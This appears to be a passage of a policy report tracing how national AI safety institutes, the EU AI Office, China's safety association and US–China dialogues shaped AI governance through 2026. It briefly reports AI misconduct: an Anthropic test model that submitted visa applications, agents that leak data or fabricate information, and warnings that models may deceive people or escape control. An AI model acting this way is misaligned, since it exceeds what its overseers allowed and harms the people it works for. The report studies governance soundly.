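Britain's institute grew out of a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's government set up in 2023. Its first chair was Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who, two months before his appointment, had published an essay in the Financial Times calling for companies to slow the race to build "God-like AI". Early senior staff included Jade Leung, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI. They held their beliefs before they took office, as Haas's theory requires, and the government may have chosen Hogarth because of his beliefs.

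The institute has far more technical capacity than its American counterpart. It began with £50 million a year, and by March 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to the annual report of its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It had also signed access agreements with the main developers. In October 2026 HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million for the institute but did not say over what period (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release and with attracting skilled people who could earn more in companies.

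The institute has also outlasted several political changes. Labour kept it after replacing the Conservatives in July 2024, and in February 2025 renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), the science secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected its focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government added that the institute would not work on bias or free speech. So although the institute lost "safety" from its name, its programme moved away from AI ethics and stayed close to what AI safety experts worry about most.

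Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT. Members of the House of Lords asked whether the institute could keep up its work. Computer Weekly reported that one of them, Lionel Tarassenko, said a new department would take twelve months to get going, "an eternity in AI". The institute kept working, and at the end of November its website still described it as part of DSIT. It seems to depend more on the prime minister's office than on any one ministry. In an August 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, it claimed "direct lines" to that office.

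These connections were visible on 30 November 2026, when the institute published a letter to Burnham from its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. The letter stated the causal beliefs of AI safety experts more plainly than most official documents do. The directors wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence that they would work on much more capable systems. The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) that they also believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could exceed people's capacity to control them.

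Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the same day. He announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and said Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office wrote in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that the institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. None of the other nine bodies has such a clear role in its government's foreign policy.

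It is harder to say how far the institute changed Burnham's mind. A cyberattack had forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline the week before, and he suspected that the attackers had used AI. He had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier. When he acted, the institute had an explanation and a proposal ready, which fits Haas's account of how experts gain influence after a shock. But Burnham had several reasons to act and might have done so without the letter.

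Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models, so it relies on their goodwill, and they think this access has been under threat. If a developer refuses to let the institute test a new model, or releases the model despite a worrying result, the institute can warn ministers and appeal to the company, but it cannot delay the release. It also has a reason to avoid offending companies whose cooperation it will need for the next test.

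British governments chose this arrangement. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would gain binding regulatory functions, and the minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Opinion had begun to change by the following year, when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of statutory access to models, of compulsory incident reporting and of any power to stop a dangerous system.

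In October 2026 the government proposed adding a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products (Smith 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). The bill had not become law by the end of November. If it does, the power would belong to the government, and ministers would decide how much of it to give the institute. Britain would also have to enforce the rules on companies based mainly in the United States, which is one reason its governments have preferred cooperation.

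### The European Union

The European AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which set it up in early 2024. The Office both promotes and supervises AI, so many of its staff have little to do with safety. Its closest equivalent to an AI safety institute is a single unit, A3. *AISIs’ Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis et al., 2024) lists A3 among the bodies that may play a similar role.

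The Office is the only one of the ten bodies with a law to enforce. The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on companies that offer general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The strictest duties apply to models that could pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations falls into this group. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

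These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could not punish companies that ignored them until its enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to ensure that models already on the market before August 2025 comply. The delay the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment software, and did not change the date for enforcing the duties on general-purpose models.

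If the Office suspects that a new model could help people make a biological weapon and that its developer has done little about it, the Office can demand the developer's records. If these are not enough, it can obtain access to the model and test it, or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The British institute could run the same tests only with the developer's consent, and could only recommend these remedies.

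AI safety experts had a large part in deciding what these duties mean in practice. The Act's wording is general, so the Office appointed independent specialists to draft a code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the working groups. Nearly a thousand people and organisations, including the companies, could comment on the drafts. The final code appeared in July 2025, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

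This is the closest AI policy has come to bureaucratic preemption. The specialists wrote detailed instructions on a subject that few politicians could have drafted, and a regulator now uses them. But the EU's legislators had already decided that developers must manage systemic risks, and the specialists had to take account of companies' objections to parts of the drafts. Like the central bankers in monetary union, the specialists had more influence over how the policy works than over whether it was adopted.

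The Office's technical staff also do not control its strongest powers. The Commission as a whole decides on fines, and its members are responsible for trade, industry and relations with the United States as well as for AI. Most of the companies the Office supervises are American, and the Trump administration has strongly criticised European regulation of technology companies. When AI officials first propose a large fine, they could lose to colleagues with other interests to protect, as French environment officials did in the Mediterranean talks.

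The Commission has held these powers for only four months, so nobody can yet judge how firmly it will use them. Dismantling the Office's authority would, however, be harder than renaming the American center. A new Commission could neglect the work or move the staff, but it could not cancel the developers' duties without the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. The change of Commission in December 2024 was a mild test, since Ursula von der Leyen remained president.

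### China

In November 2024, China had still not officially answered the question in the title of Elmgren and Guest's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* In February 2025, the China AI Safety and Development Association introduced itself at an event alongside the Paris summit. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, described it as China's equivalent of other AI safety institutes and said it had government support.

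The association is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research centres under the industry ministry. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* found no clear sign that the association was a formal government office, although the state supervises all its members. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues found no staff, research teams or budget belonging to the association itself. Its telephone number and address were Tsinghua's, and its website appeared only in English.

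Its main purpose is to represent China in international discussions of AI. It does not test models itself, but several members do. They look for outputs that the government considers harmful to China's image and, in some cases, for outputs that would help someone make dangerous chemicals. Because it is a network, the Communist Party also did not have to choose between rival institutions, several of which had been competing to become the national institute.

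Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people, credit the association to a small group of policy entrepreneurs, people who use their standing and contacts to get an idea adopted. All of them already had access to the Chinese state:

- Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, is the only winner of the Turing Award, his field's highest prize, in China. President Xi Jinping sent him a public letter of praise in 2024.
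- Xue Lan, who leads a policy institute at Tsinghua, is an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet.
- Fu Ying runs a security centre at Tsinghua that has long held talks on AI with American think tanks.
- Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, belongs to a national committee that helps shape AI policy.

They had expressed their concerns long before the association existed. In 2019 Fu led work on a set of principles that called for AI to be controllable. Xue chaired the advisory body that published ethical norms for the science ministry in 2021, including one that AI always remain under human control. Xue and Yao were also among Bengio's co-authors on *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. In 2024 Yao told a conference in Shanghai that AI would eliminate people if they did nothing.

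At least two of the four therefore share much of the outlook of AI safety experts abroad, though the group is not uniform. When Fu announced the association, she openly disagreed with Bengio, arguing that models anyone can download are safer in one respect because outsiders can find their faults. Her view suits China, whose companies lead in such models. The association's most surprising member, an industrial development centre under the industry ministry, had little previous connection with AI safety and may be there to advocate for economic growth.

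Events abroad gave the entrepreneurs their chance. Chinese scientists signed international statements on the dangers of AI in 2023, and the British government invited China to Bletchley Park despite criticism. The new British and American institutes gave the Chinese experts a model to copy and a reason to want an official counterpart. At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, several of them publicly welcomed the idea. In July the party's leadership adopted the goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety but didn't specify which dangers it meant. That September, Zeng presented a plan at the United Nations for a Chinese research network, five months before the launch in Paris.

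Chinese academics often convey policy ideas, much as senior scientists brought arguments about missile defence to Soviet leaders. The Chinese academics' contacts with foreigners were more open than those of the Soviet scientists, since several of the academics published their warnings in English.

There is some evidence that the leadership listened. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making group, held a study session on AI, and the official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues think the association's experts may have influenced this language. They also think the government supported the association mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions. If that was the main motive, the experts have gained a platform abroad without gaining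 much authority over companies at home.

Company behaviour supports the same conclusion. Seventeen Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, had signed a domestic set of safety commitments before the association began its work. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek was absent when the association presented a slightly expanded version at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. It also reports that none of the Chinese companies that had signed an earlier international pledge had fulfilled it. China's ministries do regulate AI, but a 2023 regulation on generative AI mainly aimed to prevent politically sensitive content, and the association has no part in enforcing it.

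The association's role abroad may not give it a say in foreign policy either. It can speak for China at technical meetings, but ministries conduct relations between governments. In *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), Asia Society judged that neither China nor the United States had yet built mature institutions for the AI safety dialogue that Beijing had announced between them.

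### The smaller bodies

The other six governments have mostly given the job to institutions they already had. Japan put its institute inside an agency that promotes information technology, under a director who had been chief data officer of an insurance company. Singapore made a research centre at Nanyang Technological University that works on trustworthy technology its institute. These are sensible places for technical testing, but their staff may not share the concerns about catastrophe that led Britain to create its institute.

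Canada, France and India spread the work across several organisations, and China followed their example. Canada's government runs part of the programme, and CIFAR, a research organisation with long-standing ties to AI scientists, runs another. The French institute brings together public bodies for cybersecurity, computer science and product testing under the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security. India distributes projects on subjects such as bias and deepfakes among universities and other institutions.

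A network is cheap and quick to set up, but it may dilute a community's beliefs, because each member keeps its own priorities and nobody's career depends on the network. Singer and colleagues note that when France and India announced their institutes in January 2025, neither country mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control. Experts in these countries may hold government posts without sharing the causal beliefs that matter most to AI safety experts. Counting such experts as members of the international community would exaggerate its size.

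South Korea's AI safety institute has survived a change of president. It opened in November 2024 inside a state research laboratory, days before President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. Parliament impeached Yoon, and his opponent Lee Jae-myung won the election to replace him in June 2025. Between the impeachment and the election, parliament passed a law on AI with support from both main parties. The law took effect in January 2026 and provides for an AI safety institute by name. The science ministry keeps the power to investigate and fine companies, so the institute's experts still have to persuade it to act. But a president who wanted to abolish the institute's legal basis would need parliament to change the law, whereas in the United States Trump could revoke Biden's order on his first day.

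## Do the national AI institutes act as one network?

Most of the national institutes work together on how to test AI models, but not on what governments should do with the results. Nine countries and the European Union belong to an international network that their institutes launched in 2024. China isn't a member, so Chinese experts meet foreign colleagues through other channels.

### From safety to measurement

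At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, governments declared that they intended to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Their institutes met in San Francisco on 21 November and launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In the mission statement, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Government of Canada, 2024), the members described themselves as technical organisations that would help governments and the public understand the risks of advanced AI and would suggest ways to reduce them. The founders were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. India has an institute but is not a member.

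After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government said the change reflected the pace of AI development and the members' long-term priorities. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names, and a name about measurement was probably easier for the Trump administration to accept. All ten founding members were still in the network in July 2026.

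The members' main product is advice on how to test. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what they agreed on in San Diego. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe their methods so others can repeat it, state how uncertain the results are, and explain the main findings in terms policymakers can follow. The members left other questions open, such as how much to publish and how to test a complete product rather than only the model inside it.

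Individual institutes then took on some of these questions. Singapore's institute wrote about testing complete products. Canada's argued for as much openness as possible, except about details that could help someone misuse a model, such as test questions on biological weapons. France's advised evaluators with little time or money to ask first which decision their work would inform. By the time the members met again in Seoul in July 2026, they had also finished their first joint guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance extends an American document from NIST and advises outside testing organisations on choosing tests, comparing results and drawing out a model's full abilities.

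The institutes cooperated by dividing the work and producing a common text. But that text is guidance for people who run tests, and it does not commit any government to require a test or act on a bad result.

### What the joint tests found

By July 2025 the members had run three joint tests. In the second, teams led by Singapore, Japan and Britain examined how well AI models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Government, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The members later agreed that a model's safeguards may work differently depending on where and how people use it, and that evaluators may therefore need to test in several languages and cultural settings.

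The same three countries led the third test, on agents, which are AI systems that can plan and carry out tasks using other software. The Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists the test's subjects as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office and two other members ran the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

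The testers found that agents can mishandle sensitive data even when nobody is trying to trick them. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* attributes such failures to agents' failure to account for context, such as who should see a document, and to their tendency to fabricate information. A test that covers only attacks would miss an agent sending a customer's file to the wrong colleague by mistake. Human and automatic graders can also disagree about whether an agent has done something wrong. Singapore's institute later ran a follow-up exercise with more realistic tasks and tools.

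It is unclear whether the United States took part in the third test. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* names nine participants, without the United States. However, Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* counts ten countries, and Singapore's institute mentions nine other members.

The second and third tests had little to do with biological weapons or loss of human control, which worry many AI safety experts most. This may be partly because institutes can share a test about fraud fairly safely, while a set of questions about making a pathogen is dangerous in itself. The joint tests give members practice in working together but don't bring them closer to agreement on the most serious risks.

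### How it compares with UNEP

In the Mediterranean, UNEP arranged meetings and also helped create the national experts who later pressed their governments to act. The table compares what UNEP supplied with what the AI network has.

| Function | UNEP in the Mediterranean | The AI network | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Research funds for national laboratories | Apparently no common fund | Lacks it |
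| Equipment | Instruments for measuring pollutants | Members share testing tools and engineering advice | Weaker |
| Training | Instruction for laboratory technicians | Members learn from joint tests and written guidance | Weaker |
| Regular meetings of experts as individuals | Scientists attended without having to defend a national position | At least four meetings between November 2024 and July 2026, but the members are government bodies | Weaker |
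| Shared definition of the problem | A broad definition of pollution, written into a treaty | Agreement on how to test, but not on which harms matter most | Weaker |
| Secretariat | UNEP itself, which many governments considered impartial | One member, Britain, coordinates | Weaker |

The network has no common fund, which limits what it can do for its poorer members. UNEP, by contrast, helped Algeria and Egypt produce their own pollution data. Kenya's institute can learn methods from Britain's, but it must find its own money to hire people who can use them. The network therefore connects experts whom governments already employ and does little to create new ones.

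UNEP could supply equipment by buying an instrument and shipping it to Alexandria. In AI testing, the scarcest resource is early access to the most advanced models, and the companies that own them decide who gets it. The British institute has obtained access through its own agreements with developers, and it cannot simply pass that access on to the other members.

The weakest point may be the definition of the problem. UNEP's definition of pollution linked every discharge to a harm, but the network's members have not agreed on whether an evaluation needs a "risk model", a theory of how the ability under test could lead to harm in the real world. If a test shows that an AI model can break into a certain kind of computer system, a risk model would add who might use that ability, against which targets, and what might stop them. Without one, institutes in ten places can produce comparable scores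 and still give their ministers no common reason to act.

In Haas's terms, the members are developing shared tests of validity without shared causal beliefs. They may have good reason to do so, since concentrating on measurement can keep the AI institutes together without requiring a French or American official to take a position on whether AI might escape human control. UNEP kept its members together in a similar way, with a broad definition of pollution.

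Britain's role as coordinator is reasonable among ten friendly governments. The arrangement would be harder to extend to a rival. Egyptian and Israeli scientists could meet under UNEP because neither country ran it, whereas Britain has its own AI diplomacy to pursue.

### The scientists who talk to China

The best-known channel between Chinese AI safety experts and their foreign colleagues is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four computer scientists started it in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. They and their colleagues have since met in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The non-profit Safe AI Forum organises the dialogues.

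Tsinghua AIR, Zhang's research institute, reported that the London meeting took place at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026. The participants signed a declaration in which they predicted that within a year, people with minimal technical skill would have some of the hacking abilities that only states now have. They asked governments to recognise AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat and to coordinate to prevent both. They also treated the problems in cybersecurity as a warning about later dangers, including loss of control over AI.

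Like UNEP's scientists, these participants attend as individuals and can agree on a text before their governments have a position. They come closer to an epistemic community than the institutes do, because they state causal beliefs and ask for a policy. But well-known signatories such as Yao, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton hold university posts, according to their profiles in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. They advise governments but cannot commit them to anything.

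Yao, who also helps lead China's AI safety association, is the strongest link to the Chinese state. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Yao as warning that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". MIRI is an American research institute that wants an international halt to superintelligence development, so it has a reason to look for encouraging signs in China, but Yao does belong to both the dialogues and the association.

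Governments have a more direct part in the International AI Safety Report because they nominate its advisers. The United States is not among the nominating governments, so the panel does not connect Washington with Beijing. Nominees comment on a scientific document and do not negotiate. Some Chinese ideas still reach other countries through the report. China Daily noted that the 2026 edition highlighted a Chinese government framework for classifying and responding to AI risks.

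There are also several series of unofficial talks. Tsinghua's security centre and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation, held four meetings of Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025 (Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Diplomats call such meetings Track II, or Track 1.5 if officials take part. Chinese agencies and think tanks met American participants, including the Asia Society, at a Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing in August 2026. The agenda covered AI, trade and political trust, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

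### The official channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, then held no official talks on it for more than two years. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame the poor result on mismatched delegations. The Americans sent technical experts under White House and State Department officials, while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China's science and industry ministries played only supporting roles, and Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to stabilize the broader US-China relationship.

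Trump and Xi agreed to restart official talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander think the turning point was Anthropic's announcement on 7 April that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws and would not be released to the public. Quartz (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side. The first round took place in September during trade negotiations, and China's commerce ministry described it as part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The setting was awkward because MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended keeping AI talks separate from export controls on computer chips.

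Later that month Xi visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and set up a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). Analysts saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, which is close to what the institutes already do among themselves. But in September Trump had been reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not mention testing before release. A week after Bessent's speech, the governments had still not said who would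 staff the incident channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes's *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The official channel has the authority that the scientists lack, but AI safety experts do not lead it. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls this an "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, companies, universities and specialised safety groups hold much of the knowledge about advanced AI, while governments make policy and manage crises. Xiao, as deputy director of the Tsinghua security centre, works on the expert side of this gap.

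### Has any of these channels changed a government's position?

A clear case of experts changing government policy on AI is hard to find. In 2024, after experts had warned about military AI, Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each government already held this view for its own reasons, and that they negotiated only when and where to announce it.

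Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen in November 2026, but the details come from Bessent. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later spoke of "major" military operations. The first version would cover a drone's choice of target, while the second might not. Bessent did not credit any expert channel with the idea.

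The timing of the London declaration is more interesting, but it is not enough on its own to show that the scientists persuaded anyone. The scientists signed the declaration about a month before Trump and Xi agreed to talk, and it dealt with the same danger that Bessent raised after the two leaders met in Beijing, that AI models could give new powers to people who don't work for any state. But Anthropic had announced Mythos ten days before the scientists met, and that announcement could have prompted both the declaration and the talks.

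China's AI safety association, which its founders promoted as a counterpart to the British and American institutes, is the best evidence that foreign ideas have reached China. Foreign contacts helped change how China organises its experts, but no one has shown that they changed what China requires of its companies.

This and the institutes' common guidance could support the view that the links already matter. Testers in ten governments now have a shared account of good practice, and testing before release is on the US Treasury secretary's agenda. Such influence can also be slow. Soviet scientists heard the case against missile defence years before their government accepted a treaty, and the IDAIS meetings began only in 2023.

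However, the channels have mostly produced non-binding text. The EU's AI Office can enforce rules on developers, but its powers come from European law, not from the network. Chinese leaders may also have taken the idea of human control from their own advisers. Xi told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI must always remain under human control, but Xue Lan's committee had already included that principle in the ethical norms it published in 2021, two years before the dialogues began.

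On present evidence, the channels carry methods and warnings, and governments decide separately how to respond. Some specialists want to keep it that way for now. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that Washington and Beijing should share research and testing methods without bargaining, because each will adopt precautions that serve its own interests and neither trusts the other enough for a treaty. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, instead wants agreements that put some limits on AI development in both countries. His approach would give experts more to achieve, but it would also require leaders willing to accept limits, and Trump has shown little sign of being willing.

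Xiao considers the main obstacles political rather than technical and notes that Chinese and American researchers now have fewer chances to meet. As a first step, Xiao suggests that each government name emergency contacts in the agencies that deal with AI. These contacts would help decide what to tell the other country and how to interpret its messages. An AI safety expert in such a post would take a direct part in relations between the two governments, unlike the scientists in the unofficial dialogues.

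## Could AI safety experts gain lasting authority in several states at once?

Having an expert to call in an emergency helps only if leaders ask that expert what has happened. Haas expected shocks to make leaders look for new advisers, and AI produced several in 2026. In Britain, AI safety experts helped explain the first one to ministers. In the United States, and during most of the later shocks, governments relied more on intelligence services, cybersecurity agencies, standards bodies and the AI companies.

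| Shock | Main interpreters in the United States | Main interpreters in Britain | Part played by the national AI institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos model, April | Anthropic, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the National Security Agency (NSA) | AI Security Institute and National Cyber Security Centre | Central in Britain, less visible in the United States |
| Rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks, autumn | FBI | National Cyber Security Centre | A letter to the prime minister in Britain |
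| Cryptographic discoveries, November and December | The companies, the NSA, the standards agency NIST and a panel of cryptographers | National Cyber Security Centre | None reported |

### Who explained Mythos?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, it gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Britain's AI Security Institute quickly ran its own tests. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded in 73 per cent of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to take over a simulated company network from start to finish, which it did in three of ten attempts. The testers estimated that this 32-step task would take a person 20 hours.

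On 15 April two ministers used these results in an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis 2026). They also cited the institute's estimate that the abilities of the most advanced models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight previously. Jarvis, the security minister, mentioned the tests again in a speech published the following week (UK government 2026). Natalie Black of Ofcom, the communications regulator, linked to them in *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, a letter to operators of essential services.

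The institute's findings therefore spread through the British government much as Haas would predict. But the ministers did not mention that the testers could not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The ministers also gave businesses conventional advice, telling them to install updates, keep backups and follow the National Cyber Security Centre's guidance. AI safety experts explained the danger, but the policy came mostly from the Centre, an older agency with its own experts.

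American officials had less independent information at first. In April the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of the country's largest banks to warn them about Mythos. The Fed then had no access to the model for at least three months, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) found in June that technology chiefs at federal agencies still lacked clear instructions for obtaining and using it.

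The NSA, which gathers electronic intelligence and protects classified networks, knew much more. Citing the agency's head, Senator Mark Warner told a hearing on 11 June that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An official later confirmed that the model had found vulnerabilities in such systems, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

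By then, President Trump had given the security agencies the main role in assessing new models. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that his order of 2 June told the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thought the agencies might build on the work of the Commerce Department's testing center. If so, the center's staff would supply methods, but the NSA's director would still decide which models are covered.

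Ten days after signing the order, the administration told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic thought this was unwarranted but disabled both models for all its customers to comply. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists asked the government to withdraw the directive, arguing that the Mythos models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". About two weeks after the ban, the government let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms, according to Reuters' *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

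A government can evidently restrict a model quickly without first creating a technical regulator. The directive also shows that foreign testers could lose access to models. Britain's institute depends on access to American models, and a similar order could cut it off regardless of its agreements with the companies.

### Attacks and codes

The autumn's cyberattacks gave existing agencies less reason to seek new advice. On 24 November the National Cyber Security Centre reported that attacks using AI had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency considered the attacks faster and cheaper than earlier ones but not new in kind, and thought that good security practice would stop nearly all of them. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 breach reports in the first 16 days of October, compared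 with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The FBI issued its own warning on 5 December.

These bodies could explain the attacks with knowledge they already had. A leader who hears that the usual precautions still work has little reason to ask whether AI might escape human control. The British institute's directors raised that question anyway in their November letter to Andy Burnham, and he took it up.

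The cryptographic discoveries were harder to understand, but governments had experts ready to explain them. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on the mathematics behind codes meant to withstand quantum computers, one of which described a new attack. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack did not break the American standards, although it expected the method to improve. On 3 December NIST, which sets those standards, said it still had confidence in them.

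The companies had also told the US government about weaknesses that they did not publish. The New York Times reported that the NSA wanted both companies to suspend cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team in contact with the agency, according to Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026). The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced tighter limits on access to the findings but no pause.

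This was a question for NIST's cryptographers, not for the American AI testing center, which is also part of NIST. Cryptographers come closer to Haas's definition than AI safety experts do. They accept a proof as a test of validity, and computers had checked the proofs in Anthropic's papers. The cryptographers had also agreed to keep replacing older codes with ones designed to resist quantum computers. The panel could therefore give governments a common answer almost at once. A similar panel of AI safety experts could probably agree that a model was dangerous, but not on how dangerous it was or what to do about it.

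### The White House task force

Trump announced his Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, and its membership shows whom he trusts on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders run the Federal Trade Commission, the government's personnel office and the Pentagon's technology work (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026), and none of these officials made a career in AI safety.

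Trump said the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. The public interest groups could include AI safety organisations, but he did not mention researchers or the government's own testers.

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it until about 12 February 2027 (120 days) to work out how the government should handle AI. According to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, it asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to study the risks. The study will cover cybersecurity, biological and other dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability", which is the closest of the three to the AI safety community's main worry.

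*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, but its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late incident reports. Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Pentagon official Emil Michael will build a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and similar problems. The White House also wanted the task force to prevent "overregulation", according to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

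The science advisers could still recommend a larger role for independent testers, and the reporting system will need people who can judge how serious an incident is. AI safety experts may therefore get useful jobs. But so far the authority to decide has gone to security officials, and the testing center has lost staff and stopped publishing.

### The conditions that helped earlier experts

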